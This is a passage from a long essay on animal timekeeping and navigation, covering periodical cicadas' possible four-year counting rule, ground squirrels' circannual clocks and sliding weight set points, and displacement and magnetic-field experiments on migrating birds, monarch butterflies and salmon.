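The typical nymph reaches the critical weight shortly before its 15th birthday and then waits for the gate at 16. With these numbers, any nymph that grows by between about 54% and 78% a year emerges at 17. The rule therefore lets neighbours emerge in the same year even if they grow at quite different speeds. Real nymphs do grow at different speeds. *Advances in the Evolution and Ecology of 13- and 17-Year Periodical Cicadas* (Simon, Cooley and colleagues, 2022) includes data from one Connecticut population in which nymphs in the fourth of five juvenile stages were found over a span of ten years.

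This rule produces a 17-year cycle from a count to four, a threshold weight, a growth rate and one last winter, without storing the number 17. A ten-year-old nymph might still emerge at 13, 17 or 21, depending partly on how well it feeds from then on, so it is hard to see what in the nymph could represent its seventeenth year.

Under the same rule, faster growth is enough to shorten a 17-year cycle to 13 years. Sota cites evidence that fits this. Paired 13- and 17-year species reach about the same adult size in the same climate, although the 13-year nymphs have less time to grow. Cicadas that experimenters moved to another region kept their original cycle, so the difference is probably genetic.

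### Cicadas that come up in the wrong year

Sota's rule can explain Karban's result if the counter counts tree seasons. The nymphs were 15 years old when the experiment began. The first leafing brought the count to 16 and opened the gate, and the second counted as the following spring. The nymphs also had to be heavy enough a year early, as the typical nymph in the table is. A simple counter that ran to 17 would also have finished a year early, so this experiment does not favour Sota's rule over a simpler one.

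If nymphs counted to 17 and occasionally missed a year or counted one twice, most stragglers (cicadas that emerge in the wrong year) would emerge one year early or late. According to Sota, Gene Kritsky examined 839 historical records of emergences in Ohio and classed 22 as four years early and seven as one year late. In later surveys, Marshall and colleagues found that off-schedule emergences were large enough for males to form a chorus only when they came four years early or four years late.

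Some cicadas emerged in Oklahoma in spring 2026, four years before Brood II is due there in 2030. A *brood* is all the periodical cicadas that emerge in the same year of a cycle. In KGOU's *Oklahoma will see 17-year cicadas in 2030* (2026), Kritsky said he assumed the early cicadas belonged to Brood II, which would make them 13 years old, and that people had reported full choruses. The early cicadas were still only a small part of the population. By Sota's rule, they were fast growers that passed the gate at age 12.

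Some cicadas also seem to grow slowly and emerge late. In *The periodical cicada four-year acceleration hypothesis revisited*, Cooley, Arguedas and colleagues (2018) mention a large chorusing population north of Omaha, Nebraska, that emerged in 2002, four years late. They suggest that such delays happen in colder periods, when growing seasons are short and nymphs need four more years to finish developing.

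The rule does not explain the seven records of cicadas that were one year late, or the few individuals that surveys have found up to six years early and seven years late. These may be counting errors, but it is hard to say how often the counter should make errors when we don't know how it works.

### Digging up nymphs of different ages

Rearing cicadas for 17 years is impractical, so Namiho Saito, Sota and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 17-year cicada nymphs that they dug up in autumn. They sampled broods of different ages to get nymphs aged 11 to 16 years. They recorded each nymph's weight and eye colour and measured which of its genes were active. Kyoto University's *Making the weight in four years* summarises the study, which was published in 2025.

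A nymph's eyes are white for years and turn red in the autumn before it emerges. *A Non-Gradual Development Process of Cicada Eyes* links the same change in another cicada species to the development of sight and to the hormonal shift towards adulthood. Red eyes are therefore a reasonable sign that a nymph is committed to emerging. REN, the host of the science podcast SCIENSPOT, gives these figures from the study:

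| Age of nymphs | Share with red eyes |
|---|---|
| 12 | About 12% |
| 16 | 97% |
| 11, 13, 14 and 15 together | 0.6% |

Kyoto University describes the same pattern without percentages. It adds that red-eyed 12-year-olds were heavier than white-eyed nymphs in their brood, and that nymphs at the ages between gates were almost always white-eyed, even when heavy. The second finding is the strongest result for the hypothesis, because if weight alone decided when a nymph emerged, heavy 14- and 15-year-olds should have had red eyes too.

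Genes for responding to outside stimuli and for developing an adult body were more active in red-eyed nymphs. Genes for the final metamorphosis and moult became active only after the last winter. Nymphs that reach the critical weight at different times can therefore wait and complete metamorphosis together in spring.

Nobody has found the mechanism that cicada nymphs use to count years. Sota suggests that it may be an *epigenetic* cycle, in which chemical marks that affect how genes work pass through four states, one a year, and then return to the first. The research team's KAKEN grant report, *The mechanism of life-cycle control and the genomic basis of life-cycle divergence*, calls the evidence for a four-year clock circumstantial. That seems right, since the field study covered only two gates. Nymphs that counted to 16, with the heaviest leaving early at 12, would have produced the same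 figures. The claim that no nymph stores the number 17 therefore follows from Sota's hypothesis, and nobody has observed it directly.

Sota also considers a version without a four-year clock, in which nymphs inherit the number of years they spend in each juvenile stage. In the Connecticut population, the median ages at which nymphs began their second to fifth stages were 1.0, 4.3, 8.1 and 12.3 years. The last three are suggestively close to multiples of four, but individual nymphs varied a great deal. Inherited stage lengths also don't easily explain why both 13- and 17-year cicadas can emerge four years early or late.

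A Japanese millipede with an eight-year cycle seems to keep track of the years roughly through its moults. After its first year it moults once a year, with a long winter chill controlling the timing, and it becomes an adult at its seventh moult. If the number of moults is inherited, the millipede may need no separate clock, because its developmental stage already reflects how many winters have passed.

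### Why the cycle is so long

A four-year gate would explain how cicadas keep time, but not why selection favoured such long and well-synchronised lives. The most widely accepted explanation for the synchrony is *predator swamping*. Cicadas have hardly any defences against birds, but when millions emerge at once, the birds soon fill up and most of the cicadas survive. Koenig and Liebhold (2013) note in *Avian Predation Pressure as a Potential Driver of Periodical Cicada Cycle Length* that birds can wipe out small groups that experimenters have made emerge out of step.

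Swamping explains why cicadas should emerge together, but they could also do that on a five-year cycle. Koenig and Liebhold therefore asked whether bird numbers also favour long cycles. They used 45 years of counts of 15 bird species, from 238 sites in the range of 17-year broods and 138 in the range of 13-year broods. They gave more weight to birds that need more food and lined up the counts by the number of years since the local cicadas had last emerged.

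Potential predation was significantly lower than average in emergence years for both kinds of brood. In the 17-year areas it rose slowly to a peak in year 12 and then fell to its lowest point when the cicadas returned. Earlier work found that bird numbers were also low in places within a brood's range where no cicadas were calling, which suggests that the low counts were not only due to the noise drowning out the birds or driving them away.

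This is the best evidence that the length of the cycle matters, but it has two weaknesses. Koenig and Liebhold included only species that an earlier analysis, which used most of the same counts, had already linked to the cicada cycle. That selection made some pattern likely, though not necessarily one with its low point in the right year. They also don't know how a few weeks of abundant insects could affect birds more than a decade later. Dead cicadas enrich the soil, and the effects may spread through the forest. Alternatively, the cause may be cycles in the number of caterpillars, which the birds also eat.

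Popular accounts tend to emphasise that 13 and 17 are prime. One explanation is that prime cycles help cicadas avoid predators or parasites with shorter cycles. A 12-year cicada could meet an enemy with a four-year cycle every time it emerged, whereas a 13-year cicada would meet it only every 52 years. Another explanation is that prime cycles limit interbreeding. Broods with 12- and 18-year cycles would coincide every 36 years, but 13- and 17-year broods coincide only every 221 years. Hybrids with an intermediate cycle would emerge in small numbers and be easy prey. *Hybridization selects for prime‐numbered life cycles in Magicicada* shows in a simulation that this disadvantage can favour prime cycles.

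The simulation does not show that real cicadas evolved this way. Koenig and Liebhold knew of no earlier empirical support for any explanation of why the cycles last 13 or 17 years, and Simon and colleagues report that newer studies have both supported and questioned the role of primes. Sota's rule also makes the primes less remarkable, because it allows cicadas to emerge only at ages such as 9, 13, 17 and 21. If the two common cycles had to be neighbours on this list, 13 and 17 would be one of three possible pairs.

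A third group of explanations involves the ice ages. In *Evolution of periodicity in periodical cicadas*, Ito, Kakishima and colleagues (2015) explore a leading hypothesis that cooling slowed the growth of nymphs. If cicadas emerged whenever they were large enough, slow growth would have scattered the adults over many years, making mates hard to find. Cicadas that emerged at a fixed age would have found more partners.

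Sota, who co-wrote that paper, later gave a reason to doubt that the ice ages started periodicity. All three groups of periodical cicadas have both cycle lengths, and he thinks it unlikely that each group evolved such a complicated mechanism independently. If they inherited the mechanism from their common ancestor, it is about four million years old and predates the main ice ages.

Cooling better explains later switches between the two cycles. Genetic estimates date one split between 13- and 17-year cicadas to around half a million years ago and the others to the last 200,000 years, some as recently as 10,000 years ago. Under Sota's rule, a colder climate slows growth, so more nymphs are too small at age 12 to emerge at 13 and instead emerge at 17. If slower growth is also an advantage in the cold, selection can then make the longer cycle permanent.

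An individual nymph doesn't seem to adjust its timing to serve the long cycle's function, whatever that is. A fast-growing nymph emerges after 13 years even when too few others emerge with it to protect it from birds. This resembles a devaluation test, but not a fair one, because a nymph underground probably can't tell whether its neighbours will emerge too.

### A yearly clock in ground squirrels

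Hibernators are easier to study because a laboratory can keep the same animal through several cycles. In 1957 the physiologists Eric Pengelley and Kenneth Fisher reported on golden-mantled ground squirrels that lived at a constant temperature with 12 hours of light a day and food and water always available. The squirrels still stopped eating in autumn and hibernated. They woke in spring, fattened again and hibernated again the next autumn. In later experiments Pengelley and others followed such cycles for several years.

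Without outside cues, the squirrels' cycles were usually shorter than a calendar year, often by a month or more. This is strong evidence that the rhythm is internal, since an undetected seasonal cue should have kept the cycle at 12 months. Biologists call an internal rhythm of about a year a *circannual clock*, and in the wild, seasonal cues keep correcting it.

A cycle of fattening and hibernation could repeat without a clock. Getting fat could bring on hibernation, hibernation could use up the fat, and hunger could start the fattening again. To test this, Pengelley kept squirrels at 35 °C, which is too warm for hibernation. They still gained and lost weight on a roughly yearly schedule, so the weight cycle doesn't require hibernation.

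The varied carpet beetle, whose larvae turn into pupae on a yearly rhythm, provides more direct evidence for such a clock. Nisimura, Miyazaki and Numata (2005), in a Japanese paper on the phase response curve of circannual rhythms, describe how an outside stimulus can greatly delay or advance the rhythm, depending on when in the cycle it comes, with an abrupt jump between delays and advances. They argue that only an oscillator with a period of about a year can explain this pattern. This evidence from beetles makes a similar clock in squirrels more plausible.

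### Hamsters and the timing of torpor

Syrian hamsters also hibernate, but apparently without a self-sustaining yearly clock. Short days make their reproductive organs shrink, and if it is also cold, they begin to hibernate after some weeks or months. After roughly half a year they return to their summer condition, even if the days are still short. If the days never lengthen, they stay in that condition, whereas a ground squirrel would start another cycle. Hamsters need a period of long days before short days can start the cycle again.

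A hamster can time the end of winter with an hourglass timer that starts when the days become short. The timer brings the hamster back into breeding condition at about the right time, even in a dark burrow where the animal can't see the days lengthen. Because the timer measures only the time since the short days began, if an experimenter shortens the days in June, the hamster will prepare for spring in the middle of winter.

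Hibernation also has a faster rhythm. Small hibernators spend days or weeks in *torpor*, with their bodies only a little warmer than their surroundings, then warm up to about 37 °C, usually for less than a day. *A Two-Process Model of Torpor-Arousal Regulation in Hibernators* (Ruf, Giroud and Geiser, 2022) proposes that an hourglass contributes to these arousals too. Some metabolic imbalance builds up during torpor, faster when metabolism is higher, until the animal has to warm up to correct it.

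*Frequency-modulated timer regulates torpor-arousal cycles during hibernation* (Gibo et al., 2024) reproduces the body temperatures of Syrian hamsters over a whole hibernation season. Its model uses a rhythm of several days whose speed is controlled by a much slower rhythm, with a period of between 120 and 430 days. This may mean that even hamsters have something like a yearly rhythm, but a wave that fits one hibernation season need not repeat in the next. In both models, the hamster can wake on schedule without any record of when winter will end.

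### The body weight that changes with the date

The squirrels' weight is the best evidence that they have a goal. In *Sliding set points for body weight in ground squirrels during the hibernation season* (1970), Mrosovsky and Fisher tested their idea that ground squirrels regulate their weight all year round, but around a set point that rises and falls. The alternative is that the squirrels get heavier in late summer simply because food is plentiful, and lighter in winter because they can't replace what they burn.

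To test this, an experimenter can withhold food during the part of the cycle when squirrels are losing weight anyway, and then return it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a squirrel weighs 300 grams and would normally lose five grams a week. After four weeks without enough food it weighs 240 grams instead of 280. It then has unlimited food for another four weeks. Its weight at the end depends on how it regulates it:

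| Explanation | Expected weight after refeeding |
|---|---|
| Fixed set point of 300 grams | About 300 grams |
| No set point, only a steady loss of five grams a week | About 220 grams |
| Set point that falls by five grams a week | About 260 grams |

The squirrels behaved as the third explanation predicts. They regained weight when food came back, but only up to the usual weight for that date, and then resumed their seasonal weight loss. *Rapid recovery of body mass after surgical removal of adipose tissue in ground squirrels* (Dark, Forger and Zucker, 1984) reports that squirrels also made up for fat that surgeons had removed. Mrosovsky later used the term *rheostasis* for this kind of regulation around a changing set point.

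Hibernating ground squirrels do not eat even when they warm up between bouts of torpor. Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothalamic hormone deficiency enables physiological anorexia in ground squirrels during hibernation*, traced this partly to a shortage of thyroid hormone in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that controls appetite. When they supplied the hormone there, the squirrels ate more. A seasonal change in one hormone can therefore suppress hunger in an animal that is losing weight, without the animal reasoning about how much fat it still needs.

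### A goal or a clock driving a regulator

The squirrel's regulation can be written as a simple equation:

change in weight per week = *k* × (*s*(*t*) − *w*)

Here *w* is the squirrel's present weight, *s*(*t*) is the set point, which changes with time *t* on the squirrel's internal clock, and *k* measures how quickly its weight moves towards the set point. The squirrel has a goal in Nagel's sense, since it makes up for lost weight, but the equation has no term for winter.

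Even if the rising set point counts as an inherited prediction of winter, the clock needs to record only how far through the year the squirrel is now. An inherited link between that point in the cycle and a certain weight then determines the set point. Similarly, a runner could follow a training plan week by week, and even catch up after missing a week through illness, without knowing which race the plan was for.

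The clock also keeps running when it no longer matches the seasons. If a squirrel kept under constant conditions has an internal year of 10.5 months, each cycle starts six weeks earlier in the calendar year than the last. After four cycles the squirrel is six months ahead of the seasons and fattens when squirrels outside are using up their fat. This shows that the clock can produce the preparation without any winter to prepare for. It doesn't by itself rule out that the squirrel represents winter, because a person who had lost track of the date could make the same mistake.

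Ground squirrels respond to some information about the season. *Climate change is altering the physiology and phenology of an arctic hibernator* (Chmura et al., 2023) reports about 25 years of data on Arctic ground squirrels. Over that time, the soil began to freeze later, and the squirrels started later in the winter to produce the extra heat that keeps them from freezing. Females also began to end hibernation earlier, but males did not. The squirrels start producing extra heat later because they are responding to the temperature around them at the time. To show that they anticipate a mild winter, they would have to put on less fat beforehand.

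Pengelley's warm-room experiment comes close to testing whether squirrels fatten because they expect a shortage. The squirrels there could not hibernate and had food all year, so they did not need stored fat. They were also awake to notice that the food never ran out, whereas squirrels in a cold room slept through the months when a shortage would have come. The warm-room squirrels still gained and lost weight in a yearly rhythm. A squirrel that fattened because it expected a shortage should have begun to fatten less after a few cycles without one, unless it could not learn from them.

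## Whether salmon, birds and butterflies store a destination

A yearly clock can make an animal set out at the right time, but it can't guide the animal to a destination. Young starlings, salmon and monarch butterflies leave for places they have never been to, and many arrive. Something in the animal may specify the place and guide it there, or the animal may have only a direction and a rule for when to stop, and end up wherever these lead.

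On an undisturbed journey both would produce the same route. To separate them, biologists displace animals, which means carrying them far off their route and seeing which way they go next. Different kinds of guidance predict different results:

| What guides the animal | What it should do after displacement |
|---|---|
| An inherited heading | Travel parallel to its usual route and end up in the wrong place |
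| Inherited responses to particular places, like signposts | Correct its course, but only where selection has fitted it with a response |
| A stored target and a way to tell where it is | Head for the target, even from places its ancestors never visited |

If an animal moved to an unfamiliar place turns towards its usual destination, it must have some information about where that destination lies. A failure to correct is less informative, because an animal that keeps its original heading may have no target, or may have one and be unable to tell that it has been moved.

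### Starlings carried to Switzerland

In the best-known displacement experiment, between 1948 and 1957, the Dutch ornithologist A. C. Perdeck caught common starlings passing through the Netherlands in autumn, ringed them and sent them by aeroplane to be released in Switzerland. They would otherwise have wintered in the Netherlands, Belgium, France and the British Isles, mostly northwest of the release sites.

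Pot, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Perdeck's massive avian migration experiments debunks alternative social interpretations*, re-examined the original records. Perdeck had moved 11,247 young starlings and 3,588 adults to Switzerland, and people later reported 258 of the young and 101 of the adults. The young birds flew slightly west of southwest (237° on average) and wintered in southern France and northern Spain. Their direction was close to the 220° of young starlings that Perdeck released in the Netherlands. Adults found in winter had flown west-northwest (293°), towards their usual wintering area.

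Adults found in October or November had still been going southwest, at 211°. They seem to have kept the usual heading for up to several weeks before correcting it, so an experienced starling apparently has a heading as well as a target. Each of these adult averages comes from only 12 birds, but adults that Perdeck later sent to Barcelona also ended up northwest of their release site.

Starlings are very sociable, so the young ones might have joined local flocks. Perdeck admitted this possibility but had no reliable data on where the local birds went. Pot and colleagues found ring records showing that Swiss starlings flew further south, at about 214°, and regularly crossed to North Africa, which the displaced young birds did not do. Perdeck had also moved some of the young birds together with adults, which they could have followed to the right area, but this made no detectable difference to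 the young birds' direction.

The adults' correction is the best evidence of a stored destination. Their ancestors never went to Switzerland, so the adults are unlikely to have inherited a tendency to fly northwest from there. They had presumably spent the previous winter in the area they headed for and learned something about where it was.

### Headings in cages

In the migration season, caged migratory birds hop and flutter at night, when they would otherwise sleep. Biologists call this *migratory restlessness*. In a funnel-shaped cage, the birds jump mostly in their migratory direction. *Do first-time avian migrants know where they are going* (Chernetsov and Utvenko, 2025) describes hand-reared garden warblers that changed direction during the autumn, as wild warblers do on their way to Africa. The caged birds had not travelled, so the change probably came from an internal schedule. Later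 data suggested that most such migrants turn much further along the route than the experimenters had assumed, so the caged birds matched wild ones less closely than it first seemed.

*Avian migration clocks in a changing world* (2024) reports that Peter Berthold and colleagues crossed and selectively bred blackcaps for decades and found that migratory restlessness is strongly heritable. Andreas Helbig studied the inheritance of direction by crossing blackcaps from western Germany, which fly southwest in autumn, with blackcaps from eastern Austria, which fly southeast. According to *Migratory orientation in a narrow avian hybrid zone*, his hand-reared birds kept their own population's heading even when raised in the same surroundings, while hybrids tended to choose directions in between. Some second-generation hybrids chose headings more extreme than those of either population, which *Investigating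 Factors that Generate and Maintain Variation in Migratory Orientation* takes as a sign that a few genes have large effects.

A hybrid blackcap that heads south is going to neither parent's winter quarters. This could be because blackcaps inherit a direction rather than a destination, but they could also inherit something like coordinates. In that case, a hybrid might inherit coordinates halfway between its parents' and would jump in the same direction in the cage. Researchers would have to displace the hybrids to decide between these explanations.

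Helbig expected many hybrids to die in the wild, because a route midway between their parents' crosses the Alps, the Mediterranean and the Sahara. *Individual variability and versatility in an eco-evolutionary model of avian migration* (2020) casts doubt on this. Many of the wild blackcaps researchers tracked took intermediate routes and came back alive, often because they wintered before reaching the sea or went round it.

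Willow warblers inherit their direction differently. Birds from southern Scandinavia fly southwest to western Africa, those from the north fly south-southeast to eastern Africa, and hybrids take one route or the other. Chernetsov and Utvenko describe a study that traced most of the difference in direction to two stretches of DNA, one of which, called MARB, can suppress the effect of the other.

In *Common Chiffchaffs (Phylloscopus collybita) Diverge in a Genomic Region*, Caballero‐Lopez, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) looked for the same difference in the willow warbler's closest relative. The genomes of two chiffchaff subspecies, one flying more to the west and one more to the east, were very similar and differed most in the MARB region. The result is tentative because the group got only five usable tracks from 70 tagged birds, and the region is so repetitive that their sequencing method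 reads it poorly.

Other recent genetic work has found more about timing than about place. *Parallel and convergent evolution in genes underlying seasonal migration* (2024) compares migratory and resident populations of the common yellowthroat, an American songbird, and finds parallel evolution especially in genes for biological timekeeping. *Genetics, Not Weather, Informs Migration Behaviors in a Long‐Distance Migrant Songbird* (2026) reports that genetic differences in bobolinks, which fly from North to South America, correlated with the timing of four migration events but with the location of only one, and that correlation was weak. *Migration patterns and hybridization within the Asian stonechat complex* (2026) notes that studies of several other hybridising populations have found no particular gene for direction.

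Nobody has yet found genes for a destination, but it isn't clear that anyone would recognise them. A gene that changes a bird's route could alter its heading, its response to some place on the way, or a stored destination, and the DNA sequence alone does not show which.

### Young birds that correct their course

Some first-time migrants correct for displacement better than Perdeck's young starlings did. Chernetsov and Utvenko describe young common cuckoos that returned to their usual migration route after researchers moved them 1,800 km east, from the Baltic coast to Kazan in Russia. *Flying on their own wings* (2020) reports that young and adult cuckoos respond similarly to displacement. Cuckoos grow up with foster parents of other species, so the young ones had no relatives to follow. Young songbirds also seemed to compensate after strong winds or researchers carried them from Scandinavia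 to the Faroe Islands, over 1,000 km off course.

Experienced birds do not always correct their course after being moved. *Experienced migratory songbirds do not display goal-ward orientation after release* (2016) reports that experienced white-throated sparrows did not turn towards their goal after researchers had moved them across North America. The difference between young and adult starlings therefore does not hold for all birds.

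Chernetsov and Utvenko suggest that many young migrants inherit a set of "beacons", conditions such as a certain magnetic field that mark points along the route. In one experiment they describe, young thrush nightingales caught in Sweden put on more weight when researchers used coils to reproduce the magnetic field of northern Egypt, where migrating birds would be about to cross the Sahara with almost nowhere to feed. Captive wheatears, however, gained less weight in the magnetic fields of a simulated journey than in the field of northern Germany. When researchers repeated the nightingale experiment, the effect appeared only early in the season.

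If these results hold up, first-time migrants inherit information about places, which is more than a heading but less than a destination. A nightingale can respond to Egypt's magnetic field by eating more without information about what lies beyond Egypt. An inherited tendency to fly further west when conditions resemble those of eastern Russia could explain the cuckoos' behaviour. Selection could have produced this tendency because cuckoos also breed in eastern Russia.

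Birds returning to a place they know may combine a heading with a learned stopping point. Morford, Wynn and colleagues (2025), in *Map and compass navigation*, cite evidence that Eurasian reed warblers fly in one compass direction in spring until they meet a magnetic inclination they already know (the angle at which the earth's magnetic field lines meet the ground). *Animal magnetic sensitivity and magnetic displacement experiments* (2024) reports that returning adults were found, on average, only about 5 km from where this rule would put them. The warbler could use the stored angle to recognise where to stop, but it would still need the heading to get there. Some birds may store more than this, since *Migratory birds can extract positional information from magnetic inclination and magnetic declination* (2024) reports that two magnetic angles are enough for a bird to work out its position.

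### The monarchs' circuit

Monarch butterflies from eastern North America spend the winter in mountain forests in central Mexico. In spring they start north, lay eggs, mostly in the southern United States, and die. Their offspring continue north, and two or three more generations breed and die during the summer. The last generation emerges in late summer, postpones breeding and flies to Mexico.

No butterfly completes this circuit, and none can learn the way from an older one. *Monarchs Reared in Winter in California Are Not Large Enough* (2022) cites an estimate that breeding monarchs typically move about 12 km in their lives, whereas an autumn migrant may fly more than 3,000 km. The population returns to Mexico each year, but an individual needs only what gets it through its own part of the year, which for an autumn migrant could still include an inherited target.

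A displacement experiment suggests that monarch butterflies don't store a destination. In a 2013 study, Henrik Mouritsen and colleagues caught monarchs in Ontario during the autumn migration, took some of them about 2,500 km west to Calgary, and tethered them in flight simulators where they could turn freely. The wintering forests in Mexico lie south-southeast of Calgary, but the butterflies kept flying roughly southwest, as they had in Ontario. *The diversity of lepidopteran spatial orientation strategies* (2025) says there is little evidence that any insect has the kind of magnetic map it would need to correct for such a displacement.

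Following a heading alone would scatter the butterflies across a wide area, but mountains and coastlines probably funnel many of them towards central Mexico. How they find the right forests over the last few kilometres is still unclear.

To fly back, the butterflies may only need to reverse their heading. In 2013 Patrick Guerra and Steven Reppert reported that autumn migrants flew north in a simulator after several weeks in the cold, while migrants that stayed warm still flew south. Winter in the Mexican mountains would normally supply the cold. This reversal, together with the summer generations' breeding, accounts for most of the circuit without requiring any butterfly to represent the whole circuit.

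Even the direction a monarch flies depends on how it was raised. *Captive-reared migratory monarchs fly in the wrong direction* (Davis, 2021) discusses findings that monarchs raised indoors fly in random directions in flight simulators, although some still reach Mexico or California after release. *Further Insights on the Migration Biology of Monarch Butterflies* (2021) covers 14,490 monarchs tagged in the Pacific Northwest, nearly all of them captive-reared. People later found 122, 106 of them in California, to the south. This is limited evidence that captive-reared monarchs usually fly south, because fewer than one in a hundred were found, and people are most likely to find a tagged monarch where they go to look at monarchs, including the Californian wintering sites.

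### The young salmon's way out

A Pacific salmon has to get to its feeding grounds in the ocean, back to the right stretch of coast, and up the river to the stream where it hatched. It appears to navigate each stage differently.

Young salmon migrate without older fish to guide them. *An Inherited Magnetic Map Guides Ocean Navigation in Juvenile Pacific Salmon* reports an experiment on juvenile Chinook salmon that had never migrated. The experiment relies on the earth's magnetic field getting stronger, and its inclination steeper, towards the poles. One of the experimenters describes the method in The Conversation's *Magnetic maps guide young salmon from river to sea*. The team put the fish in buckets inside a wooden frame wound with copper wire. By changing the current in the wire, they could reproduce the magnetic field of any place in the North Pacific, while a camera overhead recorded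 which way the fish pointed.

The fish tended to swim south in a magnetic field matching the one at the northern edge of their ocean range, and north in a field matching the one at the southern edge. They had no common direction in the local field. Their headings were random when the experimenters combined the northern field's strength with the southern field's inclination, or the reverse. The experimenters attribute this to confusion, but it would also happen if the two cues pushed the fish in opposite directions.

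Biologists say that salmon have a "magnetic map", a term that is easy to misread. Lohmann, Goforth and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic maps in animal navigation*, stress that it covers any use of the earth's field to get information about position, regardless of how, or whether, the animal represents space internally.

The Chinook headings would lead the fish towards their feeding grounds, but that doesn't show that the fish were aiming for them. *A sense of place* provides a better test by comparing the headings of inexperienced juvenile pink salmon in simulated magnetic fields with three directions: homeward, towards the centre of their ocean range, and along the species' usual migratory route. The headings matched the route, as they would if salmon inherited a tendency to swim, in each magnetic field, in the direction that suited earlier salmon there. A fish steering for home or for the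 centre of its range should have gone a different way.

### A magnetic map in salmon that never go to sea

Scanlan, Putman and colleagues (2018), in *Magnetic map in nonanadromous Atlantic salmon*, repeated the experiment with salmon that spend their whole lives in fresh water. The fish came from a population that people had moved from a lake in Maine to one in Oregon about 60 years earlier. Dams had separated the Maine population from sea-going salmon for at least 150 years, and the two may have split 8,000 to 10,000 years ago. Between 202 and 240 juveniles experienced each field:

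| Field | Strength (microtesla) | Inclination | Direction of the fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearing site in Oregon | 52.5 | 67° | No common direction |
| Northern North Pacific | 55.5 | 73° | South (170°) |
| Southern North Pacific | 44.4 | 57° | North (3°) |
| Northern North Atlantic | 53.4 | 77° | East-southeast (115°) |
| Southern North Atlantic | 47.8 | 63° | Some north, some south |

These tendencies are weak. Biologists measure how well headings agree by a number *r*, which is 0 if they cancel out and 1 if they are all the same. In the three distant fields where the fish had a single common direction, *r* was between 0.12 and 0.14, about what would result if one fish in eight swam exactly in that direction and the others pointed at random. Even in the Oregon field, *r* was 0.09. The difference between the two Pacific fields is more convincing, because one that large would arise by chance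 less than once in a thousand experiments.

Scanlan and colleagues doubt that natural selection adapted these fish to particular parts of either ocean. They suggest a general rule instead: a magnetic field stronger and steeper than usual means the fish is too far north, and a weaker and shallower one means it is too far south. This rule predicts the Pacific headings well and the Atlantic ones less well, although statistical tests found no significant difference between the headings of fish in the two northern fields.

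*Sense of doubt* (2023) criticises such experiments because one simulated field can match several places on earth. If salmon are even slightly less sensitive than researchers assume, the Oregon fish may have been unable to tell which ocean some of the fields represented. In reply, *Animal magnetic sensitivity and magnetic displacement experiments* argues that some animals are far more sensitive than the critics suppose. The dispute matters a great deal for the claim that a fish can identify a particular spot in the Pacific, but less for the general rule, which only requires a fish to detect whether the field is stronger or weaker than at home.

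The lake salmon therefore respond as if they had an ocean to cross. Their generations last about four years, so 150 years is fewer than 40 generations. In the squirrel model, where hoarding carried a 5% disadvantage in mild winters, about 93% of squirrels still hoarded after 40 generations of them.

The ability's survival would be harder to explain if the older date were right. Eight thousand years is about 2,000 generations, and by the same calculation a disadvantage of only 0.5% would reduce a useless trait from 99% of the population to half in about 920 generations. If the lake salmon have been separate for that long, the ability must do them almost no harm or still be of some use. Scanlan and colleagues mention that salmon might use it for shorter movements, although nobody knows whether it is precise enough to help within a lake.

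Fish that have no feeding ground in the ocean respond to the magnetic fields of the northern and southern Pacific much as Chinook do, so the Chinook's response is less likely to depend on a stored feeding location. Trout in Denmark's Limfjord may be following an outdated direction. *Anadromy, potamodromy and residency in brown trout Salmo trutta* reports that they still leave for the sea by the fjord's original eastern outlet, although a western one opened in 1825.

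### The return across the ocean

A salmon in the Gulf of Alaska can't smell its home river. According to the *geomagnetic imprinting hypothesis*, it learns the magnetic field at the river mouth when it first enters the sea, and years later it looks for the same field. Putman, Lohmann and colleagues tested this in *Evidence for Geomagnetic Imprinting as a Homing Mechanism in Pacific Salmon* (2013), using records of sockeye salmon from the Fraser River in British Columbia. These salmon typically spend two years at sea.

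Vancouver Island lies between the open Pacific and the mouth of the Fraser River, so sockeye salmon returning to the river have to go round it, through Queen Charlotte Strait in the north or the Strait of Juan de Fuca in the south. Over 56 years, the share using the northern route varied between 2% and 85%, while the earth's magnetic field slowly drifted. If the fish were looking for a remembered field, more of them should have used an entrance when its field was close to that of the river mouth two years earlier, when they left for the sea. Putman and colleagues found this pattern at both entrances.

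Sea temperature mattered too, probably because warm water keeps the salmon further north. The analysis divided the variation in the northern share as follows:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Magnetic differences alone | 16% |
| Sea temperature alone | 22% |
| The two in combination | 28% |
| Neither | 34% |

Either factor could account for this 28% of the variation, so the analysis can't assign it to one of them. That is why temperature seems to account for 50% when the analysis leaves out the magnetic field.

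This is a correlation, and two things that both change over decades can correlate without being connected. The year 2008 also fits badly. The field at the northern entrance was closer to the remembered one than in any other year, and the trend line for that entrance gives a northern share of about 61%, but only 10% of the fish went that way. Putman and colleagues point out that the sea was unusually cold that year. They also argue against temperature as the whole explanation, because few sockeye took the northern route early in the century, although the range of sea temperatures was similar.

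The adults probably don't reverse their outward journey. *Variability in Migration Routes Influences Early Marine Survival of Juvenile Salmon Smolts* (2015) found that most young salmon in these waters head north and that under 2% leave through Juan de Fuca. But before the late 1970s, nearly all returning Fraser sockeye came in through Juan de Fuca.

Salmon do not seem to inherit the magnetic field they look for. When people introduced salmon to new regions, many of the fish returned there rather than to their parents' river. An inherited magnetic target would have led them to the wrong coast.

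If the hypothesis is right, a sockeye stores a learned magnetic value that guides it across hundreds of kilometres of ocean, and its cognitive light cone is much wider than its sense of smell would allow. The slow drift of the Earth's magnetic field would then work like a natural displacement experiment, because the place where the field matches the stored value moves away from the river, and the fish follow the value.

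### The odour of the home stream

Close to the river, salmon switch to navigating by smell. In the 1970s Arthur Hasler, Allan Scholz and their colleagues exposed young coho salmon in a hatchery to one of two artificial chemicals, morpholine or phenethyl alcohol, and released them in Lake Michigan. When the fish were due to spawn, the researchers added morpholine to one stream and phenethyl alcohol to another. Most of the fish recovered had entered the stream containing the chemical they had been exposed to when young.

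Phenethyl alcohol suits experiments on olfactory imprinting because salmon have no inborn response to it. In *Evidence of Olfactory Imprinting at an Early Life Stage in Pink Salmon*, researchers exposed pink salmon to it soon after hatching and tested them two years later, when they were ready to spawn. *Behavioral evidence of olfactory imprinting during embryonic and larval stages* (2023) reports that seven days of exposure were enough for lake sturgeon, another migratory fish, to respond more than 50 days later.

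*Olfactory Imprinting of Amino Acids in Lacustrine Sockeye Salmon* points out that when adult pink and chum salmon return to their stream, there are no young ones there. The adults therefore can't be following the scent of young relatives, as a rival explanation proposed, and must be using something they learned.

### A place or a trigger

An imprinted salmon stores information about one particular stream and uses it years later. It is less clear that this information represents a place the fish is trying to reach.

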